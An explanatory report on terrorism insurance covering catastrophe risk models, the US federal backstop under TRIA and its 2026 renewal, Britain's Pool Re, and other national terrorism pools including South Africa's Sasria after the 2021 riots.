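RMS launched its first terrorism model in September 2002 before about 250 clients in New York. Insurance Journal reported that the company had drawn on game theory and the judgments of senior American officials. *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models in the Insurance Sector* (Mitchell and Silke, 2023) used technical documents to compare the three models that now dominate the market. Two of them are Touchstone, from AIR Worldwide, now part of the data company Verisk, and Sunstone, from Guy Carpenter, where Mitchell works.

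All three models contain a list of targets and a list of weapons. For each plausible pairing, the software estimates the loss to the insurer's policies and multiplies it by an assumed yearly frequency. The sum of these products is the expected yearly loss. Ranking the estimated losses by size, with their frequencies, shows how likely the insurer is to lose more than any given amount in a year. The insurer can use these probabilities to find its probable maximum loss.

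| | RMS | Touchstone | Sunstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | about 7,000, in seven countries | about 300,000, in the United States only | about 1.3 million, in 241 countries and territories |
| Smallest bomb | 272 kg | 226 kg | under 25 kg |
| Damage | varies with a building's height, age, construction and use | varies with construction, use and the density of the surrounding city | fixed rings around the blast, with no allowance for the type of building |
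| Frequency | past attacks, difficulty of each attack, rate of foiled plots, city and target type | past attacks and structured expert judgment | past attacks, weighted towards recent years, then adjusted by judgment |

The damage estimates are based on the most data. AIR Worldwide (2002) worked with Weidlinger Associates, an engineering firm that had researched blasts for 50 years and calibrated its methods in extensive field tests. Still, Sunstone does not distinguish between a steel tower and a brick warehouse at the same distance from a bomb, and none of the three accounts for fire spreading beyond the immediate target.

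There is no comparable test for estimates of attack frequency. Touchstone's experts, drawn from the FBI, the CIA and the departments of defence and energy, break each kind of plot into steps and estimate the resources, skill, time and chance of success for each step. Sunstone starts from a public database of attacks. It counts an attack in the past five years as 0.65, one from five to ten years ago as 0.25, one from ten to 25 years ago as 0.08 and an older one as 0.02. A region with one small bomb at a police station in 2018 and another in 1990 scored 0.67 for that pairing of weapon and target. Analysts can then move each figure up or down by as much as 20%. If Guy Carpenter still uses this schedule, the weight of the September 2001 attacks fell from 0.08 to 0.02 in September 2026.

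Such databases mostly record attacks that at least partly succeeded. A quiet decade may mean that few people planned attacks or that the police stopped many, and the implications for next year differ. Mitchell and Silke consider Sunstone the weakest model on this point because it makes no numerical allowance for foiled plots. They also report that the models' basic workings have barely changed since launch. They suspect that insurers find the results good enough because few insurers understand terrorism and no very large loss has occurred since 2001. By their account, nobody has yet run the same portfolio through all three models, so how much the models disagree is unknown.

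Guy Carpenter (2014), which sells such analysis, also says that estimated frequencies introduce considerable uncertainty. Woo explains in a conference paper that RMS offers clients alternative "Risk Outlooks" so they can see how results change under other assumptions. This helps an insurer test a decision, but not decide which outlook to believe.

Insurers can calculate how much insured value is concentrated in one area without knowing how often attacks happen. Modelling software draws circles, usually 250 metres in radius, around clusters of insured buildings and adds up the insured value inside each one. An insurer can then refuse further policies where the total is too high. Before September 2001 no one had modelled how much insured value lay together in lower Manhattan. The modelling firm RMS places its circles on a grid, which can split a cluster in two and miss its true total.

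City price tiers come from the models' estimates of how often attacks will happen. Touchstone sorts 274 American metropolitan areas into five tiers by threat. RMS ranks cities by population, economic output and evidence that terrorists intend to attack them, and adjusts for factors such as symbolic sites and security spending. Because the software multiplies each building's loss by the likelihood of an attack in its city, an identical office costs more to insure in a city the experts rank higher. The ranking is more dependable than the prices, because the most important cities are also the most crowded. Willis, Morral and colleagues (2005), in *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, advised the US Department of Homeland Security to use population weighted by density as a simple indicator until it had reliable models of attacks. That indicator can be used to rank cities, but it is not enough to tell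 whether the top tier should cost twice as much as the bottom one or 50 times as much.

### Attackers who respond to the insurance itself

Terrorists generally want destruction or attention, and insurance pays them nothing. It may even frustrate those who want to cause economic damage, because insured firms can rebuild. Criminals who demand ransoms have a direct interest in the victim's policy, since it may increase what the victim can pay.

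In *Ransomware Economics* (2023), Tom Meurs and colleagues studied 481 attacks known to the Dutch police or to a firm that helps victims respond. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Among victims who paid, those with insurance paid about 2.8 times as much as those without, but insurance made no measurable difference to whether victims paid. Victims with backups they could restore were far less likely to pay.

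The finding does not establish that attackers read the policies, because insured firms may have more to lose or may bargain less hard when the insurer is paying. Either way, an insurer that estimated ransoms from what uninsured victims paid would have expected little more than a third of the actual cost. Its own policies would have changed the losses it was trying to price, a form of moral hazard that inspecting a customer's computers does not reveal. Ransomware was also a main reason cyber insurers later had to raise their prices.

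### Are intended catastrophes uninsurable?

Intent alone does not make a loss uninsurable, although insurers cited it among their reasons when they told Congress in 2001 that they could not price terrorism. Insurers have long covered burglary, vandalism and arson by strangers, even though these criminals also look for easy targets. They can do so because the many small claims let them adjust prices soon after criminals change their habits.

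Before 2001, insurers covered terrorism in Europe and Asia too. According to Woo, they inspected sites, turned away bad risks and limited how much they could lose to any one attack. But this market could not withstand even moderate losses. The Baltic Exchange bomb in London in 1992 cost insurers about $740 million in 2005 dollars, according to figures reproduced by Mitchell and Silke. That was less than a twentieth of the property and business interruption losses of September 2001. Within months of the London bombing, the main European reinsurers announced that they would exclude terrorism from their standard policies, and the British government had to step in.

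The largest terrorism losses are especially hard to price because attackers may seek them out. Woo believed that before September 2001 al-Qaeda was drawn to targets in proportion to the loss it could cause, so severe losses were more likely than they would be from natural hazards. He expected pressure from security services to weaken this link, since spectacular attacks need more people, time and coordination, which all raise the risk of discovery. RMS's *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk* develops the idea, comparing counterterrorism to a flood barrier and terrorism insurance to cover against the barrier's failure. The comparison gives a reason to think the worst attacks are rare, but no estimate of how rare they are, and it holds only while the security services stay effective.

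Investors could in principle take the risk instead of insurers by buying catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose their value if a specified disaster occurs. In 2002 Woo reported suggestions that a terrorism bond would need to pay between 12% and 20% a year, and pointed out that no quantitative analysis supported those rates. Ignoring the interest on a safe bond, investors would break even at those rates if they lost all their money once every five to eight years. A major attack also drives down share prices, so investors would lose on their bonds and shares at once, a drawback that hurricane bonds mostly lack.

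Chris Folkman of RMS told PropertyCasualty360 (*RMS*, 2013) that insurers could price terrorism effectively and that some were covering it at a profit. His company sold terrorism models. The United States had gone twelve years without an attack on the scale of September 2001, so the profits are weak evidence that the price was high enough. Since November 2002, federal law had also limited insurers' losses from the largest attacks.

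## The US federal backstop for terrorism losses

President George W. Bush signed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act on 26 November 2002. It limited insurers' terrorism losses by creating a federal backstop, a promise that the government will pay part of insured losses above a set level. Congress meant it to last three years, while insurers gathered data and built the capacity to cover terrorism by themselves, but they never did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Congress has renewed the programme four times, and it now runs to 31 December 2027.

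The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this protection. If it pays out, it must recover some or all of the money through a surcharge on commercial insurance.

### From the offer to the federal payment

Under the current terms, as given in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), any insurer that sells commercial property and casualty policies in the listed lines must offer terrorism cover that does not differ materially from the rest of the policy. An insurer that covers a building for $50 million against fire must therefore offer about the same against terrorism. If the policy excludes a kind of damage regardless of cause, the terrorism cover can exclude it too, which matters most for unconventional weapons. The listed lines include fire, general liability, workers' compensation, marine and aircraft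 insurance. Life, health, home and professional liability insurance are outside the Act, and reinsurers have no duty to offer terrorism cover.

The Act does not set the price of terrorism cover, although state regulators may limit it. A buyer may refuse the insurer's full offer, and the two can then agree on a smaller amount or narrower terms. Employers cannot drop terrorism from workers' compensation, because state law requires that insurance to cover it.

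Federal money is available only after the Secretary of the Treasury, in consultation with the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, certifies an attack as an act of terrorism. The attack must be violent or dangerous, must cause damage in the United States (or to certain aircraft, ships and diplomatic missions abroad), and must be part of an effort to coerce the population or the government. The Secretary may not certify an attack that causes less than $5 million of property and casualty insurance losses. Acts in a war declared by Congress also do not qualify, except for workers' compensation claims.

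After certification, two more conditions apply. Insured losses from certified attacks must reach $200 million across the whole market in a calendar year, a threshold called the programme trigger. Each insurer must also first pay a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned in the covered lines in the previous year. The Treasury then pays 80% of the rest:

federal payment = 80% × (insurer's certified losses − 20% of its covered premiums in the previous year)

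An insurer with $1 billion of covered premiums and $500 million of losses from a certified attack would have a deductible of $200 million. The Treasury would pay 80% of the remaining $300 million, or $240 million, and the insurer would pay the other $60 million. The insurer would bear $260 million in total.

The insurer's share of the cost grows with the loss. If the same company had $5 billion of claims, it would bear $1.16 billion, which is more than a year's covered premiums. That is less than a quarter of what it would owe without the Act, so it needs much less capital behind its terrorism cover. But it could still fail if it had insured too many buildings in one district, so it has reason to add up its exposure street by street. Insurers can also buy private reinsurance for the part they keep.

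The trigger affects only smaller insurers. A company with $1 billion or more of covered premiums has a deductible of at least $200 million, so any loss above its deductible also meets the trigger. A company with $100 million of premiums has a deductible of only $20 million. If it lost $150 million in an attack that hurt no other insurer, it would receive nothing. If the same attack also cost other insurers $60 million, the trigger would be met and the Treasury would pay the company $104 million, leaving it with a loss of $46 million.

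The Act caps insured losses at $100 billion a year, including both the insurers' and the government's shares. Above that, the Treasury pays nothing, and neither does any insurer that has met its deductible. If losses exceeded the cap, the Treasury Secretary would decide what share each insurer pays, and policyholders would not be paid for the rest. Congress has left the cap at $100 billion since 2002, so inflation has lowered its real value.

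### What the Treasury takes back

The Treasury recovers its payments through a process called recoupment. How much it must recover depends on a benchmark, the retention amount, which is the yearly total of all insurers' deductibles averaged over the previous three years. For 2026 it is $58.7 billion. If an attack causes a smaller insured loss than that, the loss itself becomes the benchmark. The rule is:

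surcharges the Treasury must collect = 140% × (retention amount − losses that insurers bore themselves)

If no other insurer in the example had any claims, the benchmark is the $500 million loss. The insurer bore $260 million of it, so the difference is $240 million, and 140% of that is $336 million. The Treasury gets back the $240 million it paid and $96 million more.

The insurer keeps the $240 million federal payment. Every business that buys insurance in the covered lines pays toward the $336 million, including those that refused terrorism cover and those whose insurers had no claims. Covered premiums came to $327 billion in 2025, so the surcharge would be about 10 cents on each $100 of one year's premiums. The Secretary can vary it by region and line of insurance.

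Larger attacks give different results, as the table shows for 2026. In the second and third rows, the affected insurers together hold a tenth of the market's covered premiums, and in the last row they hold all of them. In all three rows, they share the loss in proportion to their premiums.

| Insured loss | Insurers bear | Treasury pays | Surcharges the Treasury must collect | Treasury's final position |
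|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million, one insurer | $260 million | $240 million | $336 million | gains $96 million |
| $50 billion, a tenth of the market | $15.2 billion | $34.8 billion | $48.7 billion | gains $13.9 billion |
| $100 billion, a tenth of the market | $25.2 billion | $74.8 billion | $46.9 billion | loses $27.9 billion |
| $100 billion, the whole market | $72.3 billion | $27.7 billion | none | loses $27.7 billion |

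If the loss is concentrated in a tenth of the market, the Treasury breaks even at about $74 billion. Below that, the backstop works as a loan to the insurers that had the claims, and commercial policyholders repay it with a large mark-up. Taxpayers face a real risk only if losses exceed that level, or if very large losses are spread so widely that insurers' own payments exceed the benchmark. Even then, the Treasury Secretary can choose to recover the remainder through an annual surcharge of up to 3% of premiums, which would raise almost $10 billion a year at current premiums.

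These sums depend on the government collecting the money. Under present law, the Treasury must finish mandatory recoupment by 2029. After a $50 billion attack in late 2026, it would have to add about 5% to commercial insurance premiums for three years, when insurers would probably be raising prices anyway. No Treasury Secretary has had to do this, and Congress could soften the rule under pressure from the businesses paying.

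### How the renewals moved loss to insurers

Congress began shifting losses to insurers in the original Act, which scheduled a higher deductible for each year. Every later change except one in 2007 has reduced the government's share of losses or made that share easier to recover. The last column shows how much of a $500 million loss the example insurer, with $1 billion of premiums, would have borne under each set of terms.

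| Year of attack | Deductible | Federal share | Trigger | Retention amount | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 7% | 90% | none | $10 billion | $113 million |
| 2005 | 15% | 90% | none | $15 billion | $185 million |
| 2007 to 2014 | 20% | 85% | $100 million | $27.5 billion | $245 million |
| 2026 | 20% | 80% | $200 million | $58.7 billion | $260 million |

The 2005 renewal extended the programme by two years and made the largest changes of the four renewals. It raised the deductible to 17.5% and then 20%, cut the federal share to 85% starting in 2007, and introduced the trigger, set at $50 million in 2006 and $100 million in 2007. It also removed several lines from the programme, including commercial vehicle and professional liability insurance, so insurers had to cover terrorism losses on those policies without federal support.

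The 2007 renewal extended the programme for seven years and left the split between insurers and the Treasury unchanged. It sped up recoupment and for the first time required the Treasury to collect more than it had paid, at a rate of 133%. It also made the only expansion of the programme so far by allowing domestic attacks to qualify, where the original Act had covered only attacks on behalf of foreign interests.

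Congress let the programme lapse for 12 days before renewing it in January 2015. The new law raised the trigger by $20 million a year until it reached $200 million in 2020, and over the same period lowered the federal share to 80%. It also increased the recoupment rate to 140%. It raised the retention amount in stages to $37.5 billion and then tied it to insurers' deductibles, so it now rises without a vote. The 2019 renewal extended the programme to the end of 2027 and changed little else.

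In the example, the insurer's part rose by $147 million between 2003 and 2026. The steps scheduled in the original Act account for $72 million of this, the 2005 renewal for $60 million and the 2015 renewal for $15 million. For a typical insurer, most of the shift was complete by 2007. The 2015 renewal mattered more to small insurers, because it raised the trigger, and to policyholders, who would pay the larger surcharges.

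Premium growth has since continued the shift. Covered premiums rose from $291 billion in 2023 to $327 billion in 2025, raising insurers' combined deductibles from about $58 billion to $65 billion. If a loss as large as that of the September 2001 attacks, about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, fell on every insurer in proportion to its premiums, none would exceed its deductible and the Treasury would pay nothing. Losses from real attacks are concentrated among certain insurers, so some would still receive federal payments. But the Congressional Research Service warns that if the trend continues, the programme could eventually share little terrorism risk.

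### Take-up and price

The take-up rate for terrorism cover, meaning the share of potential buyers who buy it, is now between about 60% and 80%, depending on the measure, up from less than half in July 2002. The U.S. Department of the Treasury reports some recent decline in take-up and in the additional limits that buyers purchase, but it cannot tell whether the cause is the price of commercial insurance generally or other choices by buyers.

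The cover is cheap compared with the quotations of 2002. Insurers earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, or 1% to 2% of all premiums in the covered lines. At that rate, a firm with a $10,000 bill for those lines pays $100 to $200 for terrorism cover. The total excludes captive insurers, which companies set up to insure their own risks. The Congressional Research Service's figure of $73.2 billion probably includes them.

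It is hard to say whether this price is right. It averages about $2.8 billion a year over 23 years, which would cover one loss the size of September 2001 about every 21 years, ignoring expenses, the cost of capital and any federal payment. This is only a rough figure, because it mixes dollars of different years and the 2001 total included life insurance claims that the Act would not cover. The price also depends on the backstop, which insurers get for free, so it is not the market's estimate of how often attacks will happen.

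Insurers also make no separate charge for 30% to 35% of the terrorism cover they provide, much as they gave it free before September 2001. They now know they are carrying the risk, and the Act limits how much of it they keep. But about a third of the market still has no separate price that would show how insurers value the risk.

The Treasury concluded that the cover was generally available and affordable, and reported that stakeholders credited the programme. Most of the 18 responses it received came from insurers, brokers, property owners and others who benefit from the backstop. The market for policies outside the programme is a better test of the programme's effect, but it is small. In 2025, 74.6% of separate terrorism policies qualified for federal support. Some insurers sell terrorism cover without that support, but the remaining quarter of this specialised market does not show how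 much they would sell to everyone else. The Congressional Research Service regards the question as open.

### Why the Treasury has never certified an attack

No Secretary has certified an attack under the programme, and the government has paid nothing, mainly because the United States has not had another attack on anything like the scale of September 2001. The Act also excludes smaller attacks that most people would call terrorism.

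The best-known case is the bombing of the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, when two homemade bombs near the finishing line killed three people and injured more than 260. The Treasury did not certify the attack, although President Obama called it an act of terror the day after the bombing and a federal jury later convicted the surviving bomber on all counts. The bombers had no backing from a foreign group, but that did not rule out certification, because Congress had dropped that condition in 2007.

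The $5 million minimum is the most likely explanation. Most of the cost was medical care. Health insurers paid much of that, and the Act doesn't cover health insurance. The bombs damaged shopfronts, and the police closed the surrounding streets for more than a week, but the property and casualty claims appear to have stayed below the minimum. An attack can injure hundreds of people without qualifying, because the minimum counts only property and casualty losses.

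Certification would also not have helped insurers. The trigger was $100 million in 2013, far above any estimate of the claims, so no insurer could have received a federal payment. Certification might even have harmed some businesses. When a buyer declines terrorism cover, the insurer commonly adds an exclusion for certified acts. A shop with that exclusion could still claim for its broken windows as long as the Treasury did not certify the bombing. Because certifying a small attack can hurt policyholders without helping insurers, the Secretary has some reason not to do it.

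The Act sets no deadline for the decision. A Treasury rule requires public notice within 30 days of the start of a review but doesn't limit how long the review can take. Insurers and their customers might wait months to learn whether an exclusion applied. Representative Mike Flood, who sponsored the 2026 House bill, told the House that without past cases there was little to show how a review would work (Congressional Record, 2026). He argued that markets react badly to this kind of uncertainty.

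Over 23 years, the programme has shown that insurers will sell terrorism cover when the government promises to share the losses. Because no attack has been certified, the Treasury's ability to pay claims quickly, divide up losses above the cap and collect the surcharges remains untested.

### The 2026 renewal

Both chambers of Congress voted in 2026 to extend the programme by seven years, to the end of 2034. The House passed its bill by 373 to 15 on 29 June (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed a different bill by unanimous consent on 28 September, after its banking committee approved it by 24 to 0.

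Both bills would make the same extension and move the recoupment deadlines back by seven years. Neither would change the deductible, the federal share, the trigger or the cap. The U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), as Senator David McCormick introduced it, would make no other changes. The House bill would also change certification in three ways.

The U.S. Congress' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million for attacks from 2029 onwards. The original version of the bill would have set the minimum at $25 million. Flood described the final figure as an adjustment for inflation. The change would not affect federal payments, because insurers receive nothing until market losses reach $200 million. It would mainly affect policyholders who had refused terrorism cover,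 because exclusions that depend on certification could no longer apply to attacks costing between $5 million and $10 million.

The second change would require the Treasury to decide within 90 days of its public notice, though it could extend the review to as much as a year after the damage if it lacked information. According to a report by a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the 30-day notice only writes the existing rule into law. After the committee stage, members added the option of a longer review.

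The third change would add to the report on the programme that the Treasury must send to Congress every two years. The Treasury would have to list each attack for which it had published a notice of review in the preceding calendar year and, for each one it had not certified, briefly explain why. As worded, the bill would leave reviews announced in every second year off the list. It also would not require the Treasury to start a review.

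Under the House bill, the Secretary could no longer certify an attack once the deadline had passed, whatever investigators discovered later. Certification depends on the attackers' purpose, which may be unclear until they are identified. The FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect in the anthrax letters of 2001. After a costly attack of that kind, the Treasury might have to choose within a year between certifying on weak evidence and leaving insurers with the whole loss. Insurers would at least know by a fixed date whether the attack had been certified.

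Supporters in the industry, such as Jimi Grande of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, stress that the programme has cost taxpayers nothing. Before the House vote, Grande also said it had enabled almost every large construction project in the country. The programme has cost nothing because no attack has been certified, and the larger attacks in the table above would leave the Treasury with a loss. However, the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, expects the House bill to reduce the federal deficit by more than $1 billion, with several billion dollars each in extra spending and extra revenue. The net gain probably comes from the 140% rule, under which the Treasury profits from every attack except the very largest.

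Neither bill had become law by 9 October 2026, when the Congressional Research Service last updated its briefing. The two chambers still had to agree on one text (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). They have until the end of 2027, when the programme expires, but insurers will have to decide sooner what to write in their policies, because many of those sold during 2027 will run into 2028.

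## Pool Re and other national terrorism pools

Britain chose a different design nine years before Congress passed its backstop. British insurers pay the state in advance for its promise to cover terrorism losses. They do so through the Pool Reinsurance Company, or Pool Re, a pool in which many insurers share one risk.

### The Baltic Exchange bomb

The Provisional IRA, a paramilitary group fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, had bombed the British mainland since the 1970s. According to Mondaq's *Pool Re and terrorism risks in the UK*, it usually targeted people until 1992, when it turned to property. On 10 April that year, a one-ton bomb exploded outside the Baltic Exchange, a shipping market in the City of London. StrategicRISK's *Terrorism pool boss Julian Enoizi on the future of the organisation* reports three deaths and £800 million of damage. The damage figure is well above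 the insured loss that Mitchell and Silke report, so it probably includes uninsured damage or comes from an early estimate.

After the European reinsurers withdrew, British insurers had to choose whether to exclude terrorism too, a choice American insurers faced ten years later. If they had, some firms might have left London. Tom Clementi, Pool Re's chief executive, told City AM's *Pool Re* that neither the government nor the industry could deal with the risk satisfactorily alone. Insurers agreed to keep offering terrorism cover on commercial property, provided they could pass the risk to a new government-backed reinsurer. Parliament wrote the arrangement into the Reinsurance (Acts of Terrorism) Act 1993.

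The IRA set off another huge bomb in the City, at Bishopsgate, in April 1993. Pool Re and the Treasury signed their first agreement on 30 July. The new pool had almost no reserves, so its cover initially depended on the government's promise to back it.

### What members must hand over

Pool Re is a mutual owned by the insurers that buy reinsurance from it. It has more than 100 members and reinsures £2.3 trillion of commercial property and business income in England, Scotland and Wales. It does not cover injuries, most private homes or anything in Northern Ireland.

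Insurers can choose whether to join Pool Re. Those that do must quote for terrorism cover whenever a commercial customer asks, on the same terms and limits as the rest of the policy, and must pass all their eligible terrorism business to Pool Re (Pool Re, 2024). This "cede all business" rule stops members from keeping low-risk properties, such as warehouses in small towns, and passing on only high-risk ones, such as towers in the City of London. An "all or nothing" rule stops policyholders from insuring only their most exposed buildings.

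Customers can still decline terrorism cover, and Pool Re found in 2025 that 19 out of 20 small and medium-sized firms had none. If the Treasury certifies a fire or explosion as terrorism, a firm without this cover may collect nothing from its insurer.

The British test for certification differs from the American one. The 1993 Act defines terrorism as the acts of people connected with an organisation that uses force or violence to overthrow or influence a government, and it sets no minimum loss. In March 2026 attackers set fire to three ambulances at a north London synagogue and damaged the building. The Treasury certified the attack, although the claim was too small to cost Pool Re anything. Recent Treasury guidance confirms that one person can commit an act of terrorism, but a lone attacker with no link to such an organisation would fall outside the definition.

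If the Treasury refuses to certify an attack as terrorism, Pool Re can go to a tribunal 21 days after it reports the attack. Two security-cleared barristers and a retired senior judge decide the matter, and they can hear secret evidence from one side without the other present. American insurers cannot appeal a refusal to certify.

### Who pays, in what order

After a certified attack, each member first pays its retention, and Pool Re then draws on several layers of money. Pool Re (2026) describes these layers as of 31 March 2026. The last two columns apply them to hypothetical attacks that hit every member in proportion to its retention.

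| Layer | Size | £3 billion attack | £20 billion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' retentions | £0.45 billion | £0.45 billion | £0.45 billion |
| First part of Pool Re's fund | £0.45 billion | £0.45 billion | £0.45 billion |
| Catastrophe bond | £0.10 billion | £0.10 billion | £0.10 billion |
| Private reinsurance | £2.75 billion | £2.00 billion | £2.75 billion |
| Rest of Pool Re's fund | £6.99 billion | nothing | £6.99 billion |
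| Treasury | unlimited | nothing | £9.26 billion |

A real attack would probably strike a few members much harder than the rest. Those members would use up their retentions while others paid nothing, so Pool Re would start paying at a lower total loss than the table implies.

Pool Re built its £7.4 billion fund from premiums and investment returns over 33 years, while paying £634 million for 13 certified events. According to *Pool Re finalises renewal of £2.75bn retrocession placement* (Gallin, 2026), 65 companies provide the private reinsurance, which covers unconventional and cyber-triggered attacks as well as bombs. Pool Re issued its first catastrophe bond in 2019, for £75 million, and had £200 million of these bonds outstanding after a new issue in April 2026. Investors accepted a lower interest rate on the new issue than on the previous one, despite a war in Iran.

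In its summary, Pool Re lists £13.1 billion that would be used to pay claims before taxpayers' money, but this includes £2.37 billion of premiums it has already paid to the Treasury. The government can spend those premiums on public services, according to a Pool Re brochure (2024), so the Treasury would have to find that money again after an attack. Without those premiums, £10.7 billion is available before taxpayers have to pay.

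### The price of an unlimited guarantee

Pool Re pays the Treasury half of the premiums it collects and a quarter of its yearly surplus. In the year to March 2026 these came to £131.9 million and £101.2 million, a total of £233.1 million, or 87% of the £266.7 million that members paid in premiums. Pool Re could afford this because its investments earned £493.5 million, almost twice its premium income.

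The formula does not take into account the probability of an attack, and the right price for an unlimited guarantee would be hard to determine. Private reinsurers charged £52.2 million for their layer, or about £1.90 per £100 of cover. The Treasury received more than four times as much for covering losses far above that layer, where a claim is much less likely but could be far larger.

Under HM Treasury's *2025 Retrocession Agreement* (2025), the guarantee is also partly a loan. If the Treasury pays out more than it has received in premiums since 1993, Pool Re owes it the difference, with interest at two percentage points above the overnight interbank rate. The Treasury can collect only when Pool Re's reserves exceed £1 billion. If they have not done so by the fourth year, the claim for that year lapses with its interest, but the Treasury can count the unpaid principal again in later years.

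After the £20 billion attack in the table, Pool Re would owe about £6.9 billion. Interest at 4% would be £276 million a year, more than its current premium income. It could repay the debt only by raising premiums steeply, and members could leave rather than pay them, so taxpayers would probably bear much of the cost. But Pool Re's design protects taxpayers well against attacks that cost less than about £11 billion.

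### The 2025 terms

Pool Re rewrote its contract with members in April 2025. Until then, it charged members for each policy using a tariff with four postcode zones for property damage. Pool Re's *Members Note* (2024) acknowledges that this tariff largely determined what British insurers charged for terrorism cover. Insurers therefore had little reason to form their own view of the risk. Each member now pays a single yearly premium, which Pool Re calculates from a model of everything the member insures.

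Retentions also changed. Insurance Journal reported that in 2020 members together bore losses of up to £250 million per event or £410 million a year. The new contract has no per-event limit and gives each member one yearly retention for nuclear, biological, chemical, radiological and cyber attacks and another for everything else. A member never pays more than the larger of the two in a year, so one with retentions of £4 million and £10 million would pay at most £10 million, even if both kinds of attack occurred. Pool Re sets a minimum retention, and members who keep more pay a lower premium.

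Members' combined retention rose from £275 million to £452 million under the new contract, and to £536 million at the April 2026 renewal. The first rise looks larger than it was, because £275 million appears to be the old limit for a single event. The old yearly limit had been at least £410 million since 2020, so members' share has grown much less for a year with several attacks. The £452 million and £536 million figures are comparable, and the rise between them suggests that a discount can persuade insurers to keep more terrorism risk. Pool Re has also stopped insuring event cancellation, since private insurers had begun to sell that cover (Pinsent Masons reported the decision).

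The government kept its guarantee to Pool Re unlimited under the reforms. According to Insurance Insider's *Unlimited guarantee retained for Pool Re as members back Treasury findings*, a long Treasury review concluded that Pool Re could not work effectively without an unlimited guarantee.

In April 2026 Pool Re began offering a discount to members that include terrorism in small firms' standard policies at little or no extra cost. Jonathan Gray, its chief underwriting officer, described this as a move towards the position before 1992. Some small firms would get terrorism cover without a separate charge, as many American businesses do.

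### Closed but undamaged

On 3 June 2017 three men drove a van into pedestrians on London Bridge and then stabbed people around Borough Market, killing eight. Police sealed off the area, and the market stayed shut for 11 days. Many traders lost income but had no property damage. Ordinary business interruption insurance generally pays only if insured property is damaged, and the 1993 Act let the Treasury guarantee terrorism cover only on the same basis. The scheme had been designed for bombings, so it did not cover these losses when terrorists turned to vans and knives.

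Parliament removed the condition through the Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019. The Treasury and Pool Re signed a new agreement on 12 February, the day the Act became law, and the terms for the new cover took effect three days later.

The cover pays in two situations. In the first, the police or another authority stops people from reaching or using the premises after a certified attack. In the second, customers stay away after an attack within one mile, and the insurer pays for up to three months of lost trade. The cover excludes cyber attacks that close a business without physical damage. Pool Re's guide also excluded hoaxes, on the ground that no act of terrorism has occurred, but later Treasury guidance accepts that some may qualify.

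In 2026 Pool Re cut the price of this cover by 60%, lowered the retention and let small firms buy it for terrorism even if their policies exclude closures from other causes, which suggests that few firms had bought it. Private reinsurers took on some of the risk for the first time that year, up to £25 million.

### Five other pools

French and German insurers set up terrorism pools in 2002, and Australia created one by law in 2003, because reinsurers had withdrawn cover after September 2001. Spain's Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros, a public insurer, grew out of claims from the country's civil war in the 1930s, and South Africa founded Sasria in 1979 to cover riots and political violence.

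| Pool | Is cover compulsory? | How is it priced? | Who pays, in order | Losses paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAREAT, France | Yes, in property policies since 1986 | Percentage of the property premium, higher for larger sums insured | Insurers jointly, private reinsurers, then the state without limit | None that reached the state |
| Extremus, Germany | No | Extremus's own rates for large commercial risks | Extremus and its reinsurers, then the state up to a cap | No major loss |
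| Consorcio, Spain | Yes, through a surcharge on ordinary policies | Flat rates by type of property, whatever the location | The Consorcio's reserves, then the state without limit | Decades of attacks by the Basque group ETA, and the 2004 Madrid train bombings, all from reserves |
| ARPC, Australia | In effect: the law overrides terrorism exclusions in commercial property policies once the government declares an attack | Percentage of the premium, in three tiers by location | Insurers, ARPC and its reinsurers, then the state up to A$10 billion | None for the 2014 Sydney café siege, where claims stayed within insurers' retentions |
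| Sasria, South Africa | No, but Sasria is the only seller | Standard rates for each type of cover | Sasria, its reinsurers, then the state as owner | About R32 billion for the riots of July 2021 |

Compulsory cover solves the problem that Pool Re has with small firms, because nobody can decline it and high-risk policyholders cannot make up a disproportionate share of the pool. Spain also uses one reserve for terrorism, floods and earthquakes, so the same capital covers unrelated risks. However, its flat national rate means that owners in quiet towns subsidise those in Madrid. Caps, as in Germany and Australia, protect taxpayers but leave policyholders exposed in the largest attacks, when the Australian government would cut every payment by the same proportion.

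### Sasria and the riots of July 2021

Only Sasria has had to meet a loss larger than its own resources. Its accounts looked strong before the riots. The Parliamentary Monitoring Group, which records the work of South Africa's parliament, reports premiums of R2.8 billion and claims of R352 million for the 2021 financial year, a loss ratio of about 13%, and equity (assets minus liabilities) of R8.4 billion.

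In July 2021 crowds looted and burned shops, malls and warehouses for ten days in KwaZulu-Natal and parts of Gauteng, after a court sent former president Jacob Zuma to jail. Cedric Masondo, who ran Sasria, later said he had first taken the unrest for "one of those riots". In August Sasria (2021) told parliament to expect claims of R15 billion to R20 billion. By November it had 14,051 claims worth R32 billion, four-fifths of them from KwaZulu-Natal, the Mail & Guardian (2021) reported. The total exceeded 11 years of premiums and was almost four times Sasria's equity.

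Masondo explained to FAnews, an insurance news site, how Sasria would pay. It had about R10 billion of assets, had received R6.5 billion from reinsurers, and would get R3.5 billion from a year's premiums and R14.9 billion from the government. The total was R34.9 billion, but part of the government's money had to restore the capital that regulators require. Without state money, Sasria would have fallen roughly R12 billion short, even after spending all its assets.

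Sasria had no standing state guarantee that set the amount or timing of payments, so the money arrived in stages. The treasury announced R3.9 billion in October 2021 and R11 billion in November. The total reached R22 billion, according to Mntambo's *Govt signed R20bn cheque to Sasria for July unrest* (2022). Sasria had paid only R5.8 billion by early October, nearly three months after the riots, and R12.6 billion by mid-November. Its auditors finalised their opinion on its accounts only in February 2022, after the state's money had made it solvent. Two years after the riots, it had settled 97% of claims and paid more than R32 billion, according to Moonstone's *97% of claims settled* (2023).

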